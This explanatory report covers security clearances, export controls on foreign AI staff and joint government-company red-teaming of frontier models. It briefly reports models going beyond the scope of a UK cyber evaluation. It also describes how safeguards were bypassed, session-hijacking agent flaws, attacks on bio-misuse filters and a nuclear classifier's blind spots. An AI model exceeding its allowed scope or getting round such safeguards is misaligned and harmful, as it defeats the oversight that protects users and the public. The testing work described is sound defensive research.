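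DCSA also promised, in its plan of the same month, that people would "own every trust decision". If AI sorts the evidence and an official still decides, the time saved depends on how the 126 days of adjudication are now spent. The savings could be large if officials spend that time reading and organizing files. If the files mostly sit in a queue, faster preparation will help only as much as it frees officials to take the next case. DCSA has not published a breakdown that would show which is the case. A separate service, eVetting, already automates adjudication for simpler cases, and the council reports that 39 of a planned 68 agencies use it.

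### Two engineers

In this example, an engineer who has never held a clearance needs Top Secret access. Her company has found a sponsor, but it has no facility clearance and no cleared executives. It also has no foreign investors. Day 0 is when DCSA's welcome email arrives.

The company sends its executives' investigation requests on day 45. Investigation currently averages 97 days and adjudication 126, so the executives become eligible on day 268, and the company cannot get its final clearance before then. When a company puts forward its executives, the rule lets it also put forward employees who need classified access to negotiate the contract or prepare the bid. If the engineer is one of them, she also becomes eligible around day 268. If the company waits for its own clearance before requesting hers, her 243-day process ends on day 511, about 17 months after the email.

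A second engineer, also without a clearance, joins a company that already has a Top Secret facility clearance and a SCIF. Her case takes 243 days.

| Situation | Company eligible | Engineer can have access |
|---|---|---|
| No facility clearance; engineer processed alongside executives | Day 268 | Day 268 |
| No facility clearance; engineer processed afterwards | Day 268 | Day 511 |
| As in the first row, but with a foreign owner and a year of mitigation from day 20 | Day 385 | Day 385 |
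| Facility clearance and SCIF already in place | Day 0 | Day 243 |

These are sums of averages, so a real case could be much shorter or longer. They also assume that DCSA accepts the company's package the first time, which it usually doesn't. The Defense Department's average of 180 days for a facility clearance would give an earlier date, but it probably describes a faster period, since the same slides put a Top Secret personal clearance at 80 days.

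In the best case, then, working for an uncleared company delays the first engineer by only 25 days, because personal vetting takes up most of the time at both companies. The larger difference is that the best case assumes a sponsor, without which the process cannot start. Even on day 268, the first engineer has nowhere at work to read classified documents, while the second can read them on site once she has any further approval that the material requires.

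### The obstacles and their remedies

Two of the officials Trump made responsible for section 4(c) have direct power over this system. The Director of National Intelligence sets clearance policy, and the Secretary of War's department runs DCSA. They could probably move AI companies' cases up the queue without a new law, but other applicants would then wait longer, and companies with no case in the queue would not benefit.

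#### No contract, so no sponsor

The simplest remedy is for an agency to give the company a small piece of classified work. The industrial security rule also lets an agency request a limited facility clearance for "a single, narrowly defined contract, agreement, or circumstance". The agency must show a compelling need, explain why the clearance should be limited, and formally accept the risk. The company can then see only that agency's information, and only for that purpose.

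The words "agreement, or circumstance" could apply to a partnership under NSPM-11, in which a company might need classified information about who is attacking it but sells the government nothing. Nobody has publicly tried to use this wording for an AI developer under the memorandum. Doing so would still leave most of the other conditions in place, including the requirement for cleared managers.

#### Foreign investors

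A company with a foreign owner can sometimes negotiate limits on the owner's influence. Under a special security agreement, the owner keeps some say in the business, subject to government-approved controls, but the company then needs extra review to access Top Secret information. DCSA aims to have the required measures in place within 45 days on average, while the Defense Department's slides give a figure of about a year.

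Cooley GO's *Facility Security Clearance Basics* describes another option, a separate subsidiary that works only for the US government. DCSA assesses the parent and subsidiary separately, so the parent's other investors are less of an obstacle. This works well for selling to the government but less well for protecting a frontier model. The people who guard the weights would normally work for the parent, while those with clearances would work for the subsidiary and could not freely pass on what they had learned.

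#### Drug use and foreign contacts

Federal law bars agencies from clearing anyone who currently uses drugs unlawfully. This includes marijuana users, even in California, where state law lets adults buy it. The guidelines give agencies discretion over past use. In *Building AI Surge Capacity*, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank, argues that these standards may disqualify or discourage useful people, particularly from Silicon Valley. It recommends that agencies consider drug use over a shorter past period and grant more waivers to experts who pose little risk. It is hard to know how many engineers the standards keep out, because there is no record of those who never apply.

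Foreign contacts are a more serious concern and harder to deal with, because a foreign intelligence service can threaten an engineer's parents however honest the engineer is. The guidelines still allow officials to consider how close the relationship is, which country is involved and whether the relative has ties to its government. Companies can help by telling applicants early what to disclose, since concealing a relationship also raises doubts about the applicant's honesty. The citizenship rule usually prevents the many AI specialists who are not US citizens from getting a clearance at all.

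#### Moving between agencies

Clearances are supposed to carry over when someone changes jobs. Within the War Department they largely do. The council's supplement reports that the department takes an average of up to two days to accept someone it has already vetted. The supplement gives no comparable figure for the rest of the executive branch. An AI company might work with the NSA on threat intelligence and with an Energy Department laboratory on tests of nuclear knowledge, and the Energy Department has its own clearances, called Q and L.

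Better shared records would let a receiving agency see an earlier investigation instead of asking for another. The War Department has been building such a system since 2016 and originally expected to finish in 2019, according to GAO's *Personnel Vetting* (2026). Until that system works, a company could ask the agencies it deals with to agree in advance on which clearances they will accept.

#### Too few SCIFs

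A facility clearance does not come with a secure room. Jones cites an April 2026 government audit, which found that roughly 5,000 cleared facilities, 40 percent of the total, keep no classified material on site. Their employees have to read it elsewhere, and for SCI that means finding a SCIF with space.

On September 3, 2026, the War Department announced plans to station about 50 mobile SCIFs at military bases, industry sites and other places. Mondaq's *Mobile SCIF Network Will Expand Classified Opportunities For Cleared Contractors* (2026) stresses that companies will still need facility clearances to do classified work. The mobile rooms should help a cleared company that needs one for an occasional briefing, but a team that handles classified test results every day would still want its own.

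#### Publishing and travel

A clearance also brings personal obligations. Cleared contractor staff must report foreign travel and certain relationships with foreigners under a directive that the Defense Department wrote into the industrial security rule (Federal Register, 2020). People with access to SCI must also submit writing that might draw on it for government review before they publish, even after they leave the job.

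Government review before publication is a heavier burden in AI research than in much defense work, because AI researchers build their reputations on papers and conference talks. A company can limit the harm by clearing security engineers and a few managers rather than its most active authors. But it then has fewer people who can judge a classified finding about a model, and limits on what they may tell their colleagues make that shortage worse. An agreed deadline for the review would also help, since a paper can lose most of its value in a few months.

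### Quicker and narrower access

DCSA can grant interim eligibility to a company or a person while the full investigation continues. The government has full discretion over whether to grant it to a company. Jones reports that, under DCSA's handbook, a company needs key managers with at least interim clearances, a completed orientation and no unresolved foreign ownership issues. The company can lose its interim status if a key manager loses their interim clearance.

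The council reports that about 80 percent of workers in the vetting system start their jobs on a preliminary decision, based on fingerprints, clean forms and a few productive record checks. In April to June 2026, these decisions took an average of 24 days for high-risk posts and 11 days for moderate-risk ones, though only some agencies supplied data. Permission to start work doesn't include permission to see classified information, so an AI engineer might join a project within weeks but wait months to work on its classified part.

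Interim access also carries the risk that the full check is never completed. Homeland Security News Wire recounts a report that one White House aide worked for more than a year without completing the normal process, although the president had authorized interim access for at most six months. It would be sensible for interim access at an AI company to have an end date that nobody can quietly extend.

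Agencies can also give people access to classified information for a single occasion. In February 2018, federal officials gave state election officials one-day access for a briefing on threats to voting systems. The same method would work for briefing an AI company's security chief on an attack in progress. It is much less useful for red-teaming, because engineers need to return to the findings as they change the model.

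The Department of Homeland Security runs another route, the Classified Critical Infrastructure Protection Program, for companies whose failure would harm the public. The program lets the department share classified information with them for protective purposes rather than for a procurement contract. The industrial security rule has a section on the program and gives banks and power plants as examples. Each company appoints a security contact, who must be eligible for classified access and keeps the department informed about the company's cleared employees.

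This program is the closest existing match for what AI companies need, because it is based on threats to the company rather than on government purchasing. The official list of critical sectors includes information technology, which may cover a large AI developer or its cloud provider, but it doesn't list frontier AI by name. The Secretary of Homeland Security is not one of the four officials in section 4(c), so those four would have to bring in the department or build a similar program themselves.

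### Outside experts who serve the government

The government also sometimes needs outside AI experts for a few weeks or months, for instance after the theft of a frontier model. LawAI's study finds that even the faster hiring methods routinely take three to six months.

The study compares three of them in detail. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets an agency borrow an employee and share the cost with the employer, but it excludes for-profit companies, which rules out every large AI developer. An agency can instead appoint a private-sector employee as an expert or consultant, but that person may not do work that the agency's regular staff already do. Schedule A, a set of exceptions to normal competitive hiring, allows a wider range of work but no sharing of salary costs, so an engineer from a leading company would probably take a large pay cut.

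Conflict-of-interest rules add to the difficulty, because many AI researchers hold stock or options in their employer and few would sell them for a two-month appointment. Employers also have reason to refuse to release staff, since an expert the government needs in a crisis is likely to be needed at work too.

LawAI's most ambitious proposal is a national AI reserve corps. The government would vet and clear experts beforehand, train them together and call them up when needed. They would serve as Special Government Employees, a status for short-term staff, with pay and job protection modeled on those of military reservists. A cheaper alternative is to keep experts on retainer through contractors that already hold clearances. LawAI considers this useful but unlikely to fill every gap.

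The advance clearance matters most, because if officials recruited an uncleared expert on the first day of a crisis, an average Top Secret case would finish eight months later. A standing reserve would also solve the sponsorship problem for its members, since the government would be asking for their help. It would do less for their employers, because members could not share classified lessons with uncleared colleagues.

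In section 5(b) of NSPM-11, Trump ordered something like this corps. He gave the director of the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human-resources agency, 120 days to "initiate efforts to establish" an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of experts from outside government. The director could have met this deadline, which also applied to the company partnerships, by starting to plan. No public announcement of members, applications or funding has been found.

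The memorandum leaves out most of what LawAI considers necessary. It doesn't specify who will clear the members, who will pay them, whether their employers must give them leave or what they should do about their stock. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, adds that the terms on which the government would gain access to companies' staff and proprietary knowledge are unclear. An expert from one developer might have to inspect a rival's model during an emergency, and both companies would want to know the rules before agreeing to take part.

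## Access for foreign employees

Clearance rules keep nearly all AI specialists who are not US citizens out of classified work, and export law can bar them from unclassified technology at their own company. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to cut off Anthropic's foreign staff from the company's two newest models. Trump had offered AI companies help with vetting their staff a week earlier, in NSPM-11.

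### Eighteen days in June

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 went to a small group of organizations with fewer safeguards, for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said the administration had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause the release.

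On the evening of June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company to get a license before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report. The order used export law's term "foreign person", which excludes US citizens, permanent residents, and people with refugee or asylum status. It therefore applied to an engineer on a work visa in San Francisco as well as a customer in Paris. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. It also cut off its own foreign employees' access.

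The two sides disagreed about how serious the Amazon finding was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said the bypass could make a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it had tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Foreign employees lost access because of a weakness in the filters on a public product, and neither account describes any wrongdoing by them.

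On June 18, four House members asked Lutnick what evidence he had, whether he had followed the interagency process in the statute, and whether other developers would get similar letters (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), later told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

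On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, along with a list of approved organizations and their foreign staff. He left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). For four days, Anthropic's foreign employees could use Mythos 5 without a license but still needed one for Fable 5, the version with more safeguards. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. He did not promise to exempt future models, and Just Security warns that any developer could receive a letter imposing similar controls.

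### What counts as an export

When a company in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, the Bureau of Industry and Security treats the release as an export to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. This is called a deemed export. Under this rule, a Texas chip company that shows an Indian engineer a controlled manufacturing process has exported the process to India, even if the engineer never leaves Texas. Whether the company needs a license depends on the technology and the country, and most technology not on the control list needs none.

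Technology is released to a person only if they learn something about it, for example by reading a document or talking to a colleague. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS explained in 2016 that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release and that potential access alone is not one.

Model weights are the simplest case for an AI company. Rozenshtein calls them "the actual technology item itself", so giving a foreign engineer access to them is probably a release. But the control list no longer includes them. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that the Biden administration added the weights of some advanced models in January 2025, the Trump administration declined to enforce that rule, and BIS formally removed the entry on November 19, 2026. A company can now usually let foreign staff handle weights without a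 license, unless it has received a letter like Anthropic's.

Ordinary use of a model is harder to call an export, because the user sees the answers but not the weights. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised companies that remote access to cloud software was not an export. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes Lutnick's use of the rules against model access as novel. In January, the House passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that members thought BIS lacked it. A customer with employees in Canada sued over the June letter, but there is no known ruling on whether using a model counts as an export.

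Lutnick's defenders could answer that access gives away much of a model's value by letting a rival distill it. The *Harvard Law Review* essay argues that this answer is unconvincing. A skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct source code from a program's machine-readable version, yet BIS does not treat giving that version to a foreign person in the United States as a deemed export.

At an ordinary defense supplier, controlled information sits in documents that staff can label and lock away before a foreign colleague sees them. An AI model, however, may write the information for the first time in reply to a question. Under the general export rules, "technology" includes information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and Rozenshtein thinks this arguably covers some of a model's answers. If so, a foreign researcher receives controlled technology when such an answer appears on her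 screen, not when she gets an account, and by then it is too late to apply for a license.

A foreign employee's question to a model may give little indication of whether the answer will fall under export controls. The same question about a chemical reaction could produce a textbook passage, which is exempt because it is already public, or an unpublished detail that is controlled. The risk is highest with unreleased models, which are usually more capable than the public versions and have fewer restrictions.

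### Stricter rules for weapons

BIS's rules mainly cover civilian technology that may also have military uses. The State Department controls weapons and technical data about them under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Both agencies exempt U.S. permanent residents, but they determine nationality differently. If a researcher was born in China and later became a Canadian citizen, BIS treats her as Canadian, while the State Department also considers her Chinese citizenship.

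Chinese nationals face much stricter treatment under the arms rules than under the rules for civilian technology. For civilian technology, BIS has exceptions that let companies share some controlled items with nationals of partner countries without a license. Just Security finds no comparable exception for Chinese nationals, so the company has to apply for a license for each person, submit a résumé for BIS to assess, and keep the employee off the controlled work while it waits. BIS may still approve the application, but the State Department's policy is to deny licenses for Chinese nationals, so applying under the arms rules is close to pointless.

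A company can't always tell beforehand which agency's rules a model's answer will fall under. Just Security concludes that AI companies may need to keep Chinese nationals out of work designed to draw weapons information from a model, such as some chemical and biological tests, while letting them use the models for other work.

### A control plan for one researcher

Companies that handle controlled technology usually write a technology control plan, which sets out who may access it and under what safeguards. BIS's guidance lists six elements: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. The example below is invented.

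Wen, a Chinese citizen on a work visa, has spent three years improving how an AI company's models write code. Her manager wants to move her to a team that tests whether an unreleased model could help someone make a nerve agent. Nerve agents are on the US munitions list, so arms export rules could cover some of the model's answers.

The plan starts with management commitment. An executive has given the company's export-control officer written authority to stop a transfer, even when a launch is waiting for the results. The manager sends the request to this officer before anyone gives Wen access to the team's files.

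The officer then screens Wen by confirming her citizenship and immigration status, checking her name against sanctions lists, and asking about travel, foreign contacts and outside business. Having no worrying contacts would count in her favor for most sensitive jobs, but even then the State Department would very probably refuse a license. The officer therefore keeps her away from the weapons questions and the model's answers. Wen can still write the software that runs the tests and check it with harmless chemistry questions.

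The information security team sets Wen's computer permissions to match that decision. Her account can't open the test transcripts or reach the version of the model that answers weapons questions. The company logs all staff prompts to internal models and the models' replies. If her ordinary coding assistant mistakenly gives her controlled information, the company can see exactly what she received and report it to the government.

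For physical security, the testers work in a locked room so that Wen can't read an answer on a colleague's screen. In training, they learn that describing a result to her over lunch could also be a release. For self-evaluation, the company checks its logs and door records every few months, tests whether the restrictions work, and asks whether Wen's job or immigration status has changed.

If the team were instead testing whether the model could break into computer networks, BIS's rules would be more likely to apply, and the company could seek a license for Wen. If she became a permanent resident, neither agency would count her as a foreign person, and the company could immediately assign her to the nerve-agent tests, even though she would still have relatives in China and any pressure on them would be unchanged.

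The plan leaves one gap that no company can fully close, because filters and permissions work only if someone has foreseen the kind of question that produces controlled information. Researchers test unreleased models partly to find out what those models can do, so nobody can foresee every such question.

### Classified work

Executive Order 12968, which President Bill Clinton signed in 1995, restricts security clearances to US citizens, so permanent residents are not eligible. An agency may make a narrow exception and give a non-citizen with special expertise limited access to classified information if it has compelling reasons and investigators can cover the last ten years of the person's life. Under the industrial security rule, a contractor's non-citizen employees can receive this limited access authorization for a specific contract if no suitable citizen is readily available.

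The authorization goes no higher than Secret. It does not cover intelligence information, nuclear weapons data, or anything the United States would not release to the person's own country. A British engineer might therefore be allowed to read a Secret report on how testers got past a model's safeguards, but a Chinese citizen who had built those safeguards almost certainly would not be, because the United States releases almost no classified information to China.

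In April 2026 Katrina Mulligan, of OpenAI's national security team, called for a fast track to citizenship for foreign AI staff, according to Infobae's *El arresto de un ingeniero de OpenAI reavivó temores sobre la contratación* (2026), a *Washington Post* report in Spanish. A fast track would remove the citizenship obstacle, but new citizens would still go through the normal clearance process.

### How many researchers are foreign

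| Figure | Group | Date |
|---|---|---|
| About 70 percent foreign-born or foreign-educated | Leading AI researchers based in the United States | July 2023 |
| 38 percent with an undergraduate education in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier | Authors at the NeurIPS conference and other leading AI conferences | 2024 |
| About half American | The world's top 300 AI researchers | April 2026 |

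Just Security takes the 70 percent figure from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University research group, and the conference figures from the think tank MacroPolo. It also cites MacroPolo's finding that 72 percent of AI researchers educated in China now work at US institutions. Mulligan made the estimate for the top 300.

These figures don't show how many people a ban on foreign staff would affect. A professor who was born in Shanghai and became a US citizen 20 years ago counts as foreign-born, and an American who studied in London counts as foreign-educated. AI companies don't publish the relevant number, which is how many of their employees are neither citizens nor permanent residents. Mulligan said only that a significant share of OpenAI's staff were not citizens, and that some were Chinese. The figures do show that US companies depend heavily on people who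 came from abroad, and that discouraging others from coming would hurt these companies.

### Bar, screen or leave it to companies

Some members of the administration suggested barring foreign employees from frontier models, but industry objections kept the idea out of the June executive order, according to a report in The Information cited by Just Security. In March Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told a court that the department's concerns about Anthropic included its reliance on staff with ties to China. Infobae reported that after the arrest at OpenAI in October, Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons maker Anduril, and the investor Shaun Maguire argued for hiring US citizens.

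There is a serious argument for limiting foreign employees' access, because pressure on relatives abroad can begin after an engineer has passed every check. A spy can also do damage without stealing a model. Amy Kremer, chair of the advocacy group Humans First, pointed out in remarks carried by Mint that a spy can learn a lot from a company's research plans and the names of its partners.

A ban on "foreign persons", the category in Lutnick's letter, would not have covered Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI or Linwei Ding at Google, because both were permanent residents at the time of the conduct at issue. A citizens-only rule would have excluded both men, along with every other permanent resident. An employer that adopted such a rule when no law required it could face a discrimination claim. A rule that barred Alfozan only from the models would still have allowed him into the conference room.

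A ban could also move knowledge abroad. An experienced researcher who loses a job in California still remembers most of what he learned there, and the Chinese government runs programs to recruit such researchers. Rozenshtein adds that a control on model weights could shut out some of the people needed to fix the flaws that worry officials. In June, Anthropic was training a new filter to block the Amazon technique while its foreign staff were cut off from the models. The company hasn't said whether their loss of access slowed the work.

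Just Security favors screening people by their contacts and conduct, with the strictest checks for those who could do the most harm. Such screening would have given OpenAI something to ask Alfozan about. The venture firm that lists him also has a member of the Saudi royal family as a partner. In a September 2026 podcast, Alfozan spoke of eventually taking his skills home, as many honest engineers do.

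Just Security borrows its contacts test from an arms rule that covers ties to countries under US arms restrictions. That list includes China but not Saudi Arabia, so a company that copied it along with the test would have missed Alfozan's Saudi ties. The same screening could have caught Ding only through a repeat check after his uploads had begun, and only if he had answered truthfully or Google had independently found his contact with a Chinese startup.

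An advantage of leaving access decisions to companies is that managers know who needs access to what and can withdraw it in minutes. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to protect their secrets. But a company would bear only part of the harm if a hostile state used its stolen model against other people, so it may spend too little on prevention. Google and OpenAI were both free to make these decisions themselves, and Google took far too long to notice what Ding was doing. In September, Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a middle course, under which AI companies that do business with the Pentagon would have to tell officials how they screen staff and manage threats.

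Two cases are too few to show how often foreign staff steal, and Infobae notes that arrests and convictions are rare relative to the size of the foreign workforce. But the two cases suggest that immigration status is a poor guide to who needs checking. Screening should therefore cover everyone with access to the weights or the most sensitive tests, including citizens, and nationality bars should stay limited to the weapons work where the law already imposes them.

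Companies could also plan much more easily if Commerce published what it intends to control. Mayer Brown suggests BIS could identify the capabilities it is concerned about and list them in an existing holding category for new technologies. A developer could then work out before a launch which employees needed a license, and apply while those employees were still free to do other work.

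## How government and companies test models together

The Commerce Department, which restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, also runs the federal center that tests such models with their developers' consent. The center, called CAISI until this autumn and now CAISSI, had been red-teaming commercial models for more than a year when Trump offered companies joint red-team exercises in NSPM-11. Public accounts of its work describe attacks on models and on products built from them. The wording of Trump's offer could also cover government testers trying to break into a company and take its weights, but the public accounts do not describe this kind of test.

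### The agreements

The center announced its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. On May 5, 2026, it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements allow tests before and after a model's release, as well as joint research. Developers often hand over models with some or all of their safeguards removed. Staff from other agencies can take part, and the agreements support testing in classified settings.

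Companies join voluntarily, and officials do not block releases, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). A developer could therefore launch a model despite a worrying test result. But five weeks after the new agreements, Lutnick's letter to Anthropic showed that the department could use export law when it disliked a release.

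The center counted more than 40 evaluations by May, including some of unreleased models, but the count is hard to interpret because NIST did not name the models, say how long the tests lasted or mention any release that a company changed because of them. A brief check of a public chatbot and several months of work on an unreleased model could each count as one evaluation. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) argues that the center's credibility will depend on whether its assessments change what companies release, which the count does not show.

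### A test from start to finish

A general agreement allows testing, but before each test the company and the testers still have to settle what they will examine, how much access the testers get, who may read the results and whom to call if something goes wrong. Access affects the result most, because it determines which questions the testers can answer.

| Access | What testers can learn | What it leaves open |
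|---|---|---|
| The public product | Whether an ordinary customer could get dangerous help | Whether a refusal came from the safeguards or from the model's ignorance |
| A version without safeguards | What the model can do once someone gets past its protections | How hard it is to get past them |
| Live scores from the company's filters | How close an attempt came to succeeding | How an attacker without the scores would fare |
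| Internal documents on safeguards and known flaws | Where weaknesses are most likely | Whether the documents match the running system |

Suppose a tester asks a model for help with a dangerous biology experiment and the public version refuses. If the unprotected version gives a useless answer, the model probably lacks the knowledge, and a hole in the filter would matter little. If it gives a correct and detailed answer, only the filter keeps customers from getting that knowledge. Testers can then switch protections on and off separately to see which ones work.

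The test environment depends on the danger being tested. For questions about biology, testers may need only a special account on the company's servers. Testing an agent that can attack computers requires a cyber range, an imitation network where the agent can break into machines that nobody uses. If the company copies a model's weights to a government computer, that computer needs protection as strong as the company's own.

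Few people know both the dangerous subject and how to attack a model, so testing teams combine specialists in each. When testers find a flaw, they tell the company's engineers what happened, how to reproduce it and how much harm it could do. They should report a serious flaw immediately rather than wait for the final report. The engineers decide which flaws are real and urgent, then fix the product's code, retrain a filter or change how they enforce the rules on accounts.

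The same testers then try variations on the original attack, because engineers can easily block the reported example but leave similar attacks working. In 2025, OpenAI's engineers met British government testers about once a week while repeating this cycle, and Anthropic was in daily contact with its government testers at critical times.

#### What each side contributes

Only the company can supply an unreleased model, turn off its protections, explain how they work and repair them. It also sees how customers use the product. Government testers can draw on knowledge that a company cannot lawfully hold or would struggle to collect. The Georgetown research group CSET points to intelligence on foreign attackers, long experience in cybersecurity, and classified data on chemical and biological risks. A nuclear weapons scientist can also tell whether Claude's answer about warhead design is correct,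 which an Anthropic engineer may be unable to do.

Officials at Anthropic and NNSA, the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, made this argument in Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). They had an interest in praising their partnership, but the argument is hard to dispute for nuclear weapons. It is weaker for ordinary software security, where companies can hire skilled testers or pay the public to report flaws. Anthropic pays for public reports and finds that they are numerous and varied, while specialist teams are better at finding subtle problems.

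### What testers found in 2025

The best-documented American case concerns ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI studied the system through early access and later attacked the released version. In July 2025 it found two previously unknown security flaws. Under certain conditions, they would have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI's attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI reporting them, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

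CAISI at first thought that nobody could exploit these flaws because other protections would prevent it. It found a way around those protections only after further analysis. If the testers had stopped after their first assessment, they would have reported two harmless flaws in a product that customers already had.

OpenAI's work with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lasted longer. From May 2025, AISI attacked the protections meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping anyone make a biological weapon. OpenAI gave the testers unreleased versions of those protections, its internal rules on biological misuse, and models without some of their guardrails. It also let them read the reasoning of the AI monitors that check for abuse. The testers sent more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to fix the product, and others led it to retrain filters or change how it enforced its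 rules.

AISI concluded that the protections had become substantially stronger. By the end, finding a universal attack took sophisticated methods and triggered many alerts, so an ordinary attacker would probably have been banned before finishing. AISI's testers could continue because OpenAI had switched off account bans for them.

Anthropic gave US and UK government testers several early versions of the filters that protect its Claude models. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists several kinds of weakness they found, some before release and some after. Anthropic patched one group of flaws directly. For another, it redesigned its safeguard architecture, because a patch would have stopped one attack but left the underlying weakness. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic did not give repair times, so outsiders cannot compare how quickly the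 two companies fixed flaws.

All these details come from the companies, which chose what to disclose and had reason to choose successes. The government's own account, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), confirms that the work led to security improvements but refers readers to the companies' posts for details. But a company has little to gain from inventing a flaw that let strangers take over its customers' sessions. These cases are good evidence that joint tests can find serious problems and get them fixed, though they don't show how often a test finds nothing or how many flaws the testers missed.

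### The nuclear filter

In April 2024 Anthropic and NNSA began testing whether Claude could reveal dangerous information about nuclear weapons. After a year of tests in a secure environment, they started building a filter that sorts worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy.

NNSA could not give Anthropic nuclear secrets, and Anthropic wanted to protect its users' conversations. NNSA therefore wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that Anthropic's team could use, and Anthropic's staff turned the list into a filter. They generated artificial prompts, some harmful and some harmless, and ran them through the filter. NNSA checked whether the results matched the correct labels, and Anthropic made changes and repeated the process. The weapons experts never had to read users' messages, but anything too secret for the list could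 not go directly into the filter.

The test used more than 300 artificial prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The filter caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms on the harmless ones. Overall, Anthropic found that 96.2 percent of the filter's labels were correct. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that the filter labeled 5.2 percent of the harmful conversations as benign.

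Anthropic did not publish the number of prompts of each kind, but the error rates allow an estimate. The filter raised no false alarms, so every error was a missed harmful prompt. These were 3.8 percent of all prompts and 5.2 percent of the harmful ones, so about 73 percent of the prompts (3.8 divided by 5.2) must have been harmful. In a test of 300 prompts, that means roughly 220 harmful ones, of which the filter missed about 11, and 80 harmless ones.

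Eighty harmless prompts are too few to establish that false alarms are rare. A filter that wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless conversations would have about a 45 percent chance of classifying all 80 correctly. If Claude's users held 100,000 harmless conversations on nuclear subjects and ten harmful ones, that filter would flag about 1,000 of the harmless conversations and nine or ten of the harmful ones, and someone would have to separate the two.

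The filter raised some false alarms when Anthropic applied it to part of Claude's real traffic. When nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, the filter flagged people who were only discussing current events. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. Anthropic said the filter worked well in real use, but did not publish a false-alarm rate for it.

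The share of dangerous conversations that the filter misses in real use is even harder to measure, because nobody has a list of all the dangerous ones. Anthropic reports that the filter caught some of the company's red-teamers, who did not know it was running. That is encouraging, but their prompts were deliberately alarming, and a person who wanted to build a weapon would try to sound like a student. The 5.2 percent figure also doesn't show whether the misses had something in common. If they were all about one topic, a person asking about that topic might get past the filter every time.

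Even so, the project produced a filter that neither side could easily have built alone, and Anthropic put it to use. Anthropic planned to share the method through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar filters with NNSA. Better evidence of how well the filter works would come from new prompts that NNSA wrote and kept from Anthropic until the test, including many more harmless ones and some in which the user hides his purpose.

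### Britain's more public approach

Britain's AISI publishes more of its findings than the American center, so outsiders can learn more from its work. Even a few details about a test can be informative. On July 25, 2026, AISI began a routine cyber evaluation on controlled ranges built to resemble real networks. In some cases, models from OpenAI and another developer went beyond the scope of the test. AISI told OpenAI on August 3, and OpenAI published an account.

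The public therefore knows when this test started, what kind of environment it used, what went wrong and how long the company waited to hear about it. NIST's announcement of more than 40 American evaluations gives none of these details for any of them. The details of the British test came through a company's disclosure, so even there the public partly depends on a developer's willingness to share information.

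There are good reasons to withhold some test results. A precise description of a flaw helps attackers until the company fixes it, and sometimes afterwards if other developers' models share the flaw. A company might also refuse to lend an unreleased model to testers who would reveal its abilities to competitors. But these reasons apply mainly to methods and unreleased products, and don't justify withholding how long a test lasted, what access the testers had or how many serious flaws remain unfixed after a model's release. A bank or hospital choosing a model could use those facts to tell a thorough test from a quick one.

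### Why a clean result is weak evidence

Limited time restricts what testers can find. Developers usually want results before a planned launch, and testers need part of that period to learn how the system works. Both OpenAI and Anthropic say that long partnerships find more than single evaluations. The ChatGPT Agent case supports this view, since CAISI had studied the system before its release and still misjudged the flaws at first.

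A test result applies only to the version of the model that was tested. The company may later retrain the model, adjust a filter or connect the model to new tools. A model that could only answer questions during the test might be able to send emails and run programs a month later. Retesting after every small update would be impractical, but companies and testers can reduce the risk of relying on outdated results by recording the exact version tested and agreeing beforehand which changes call for another test.

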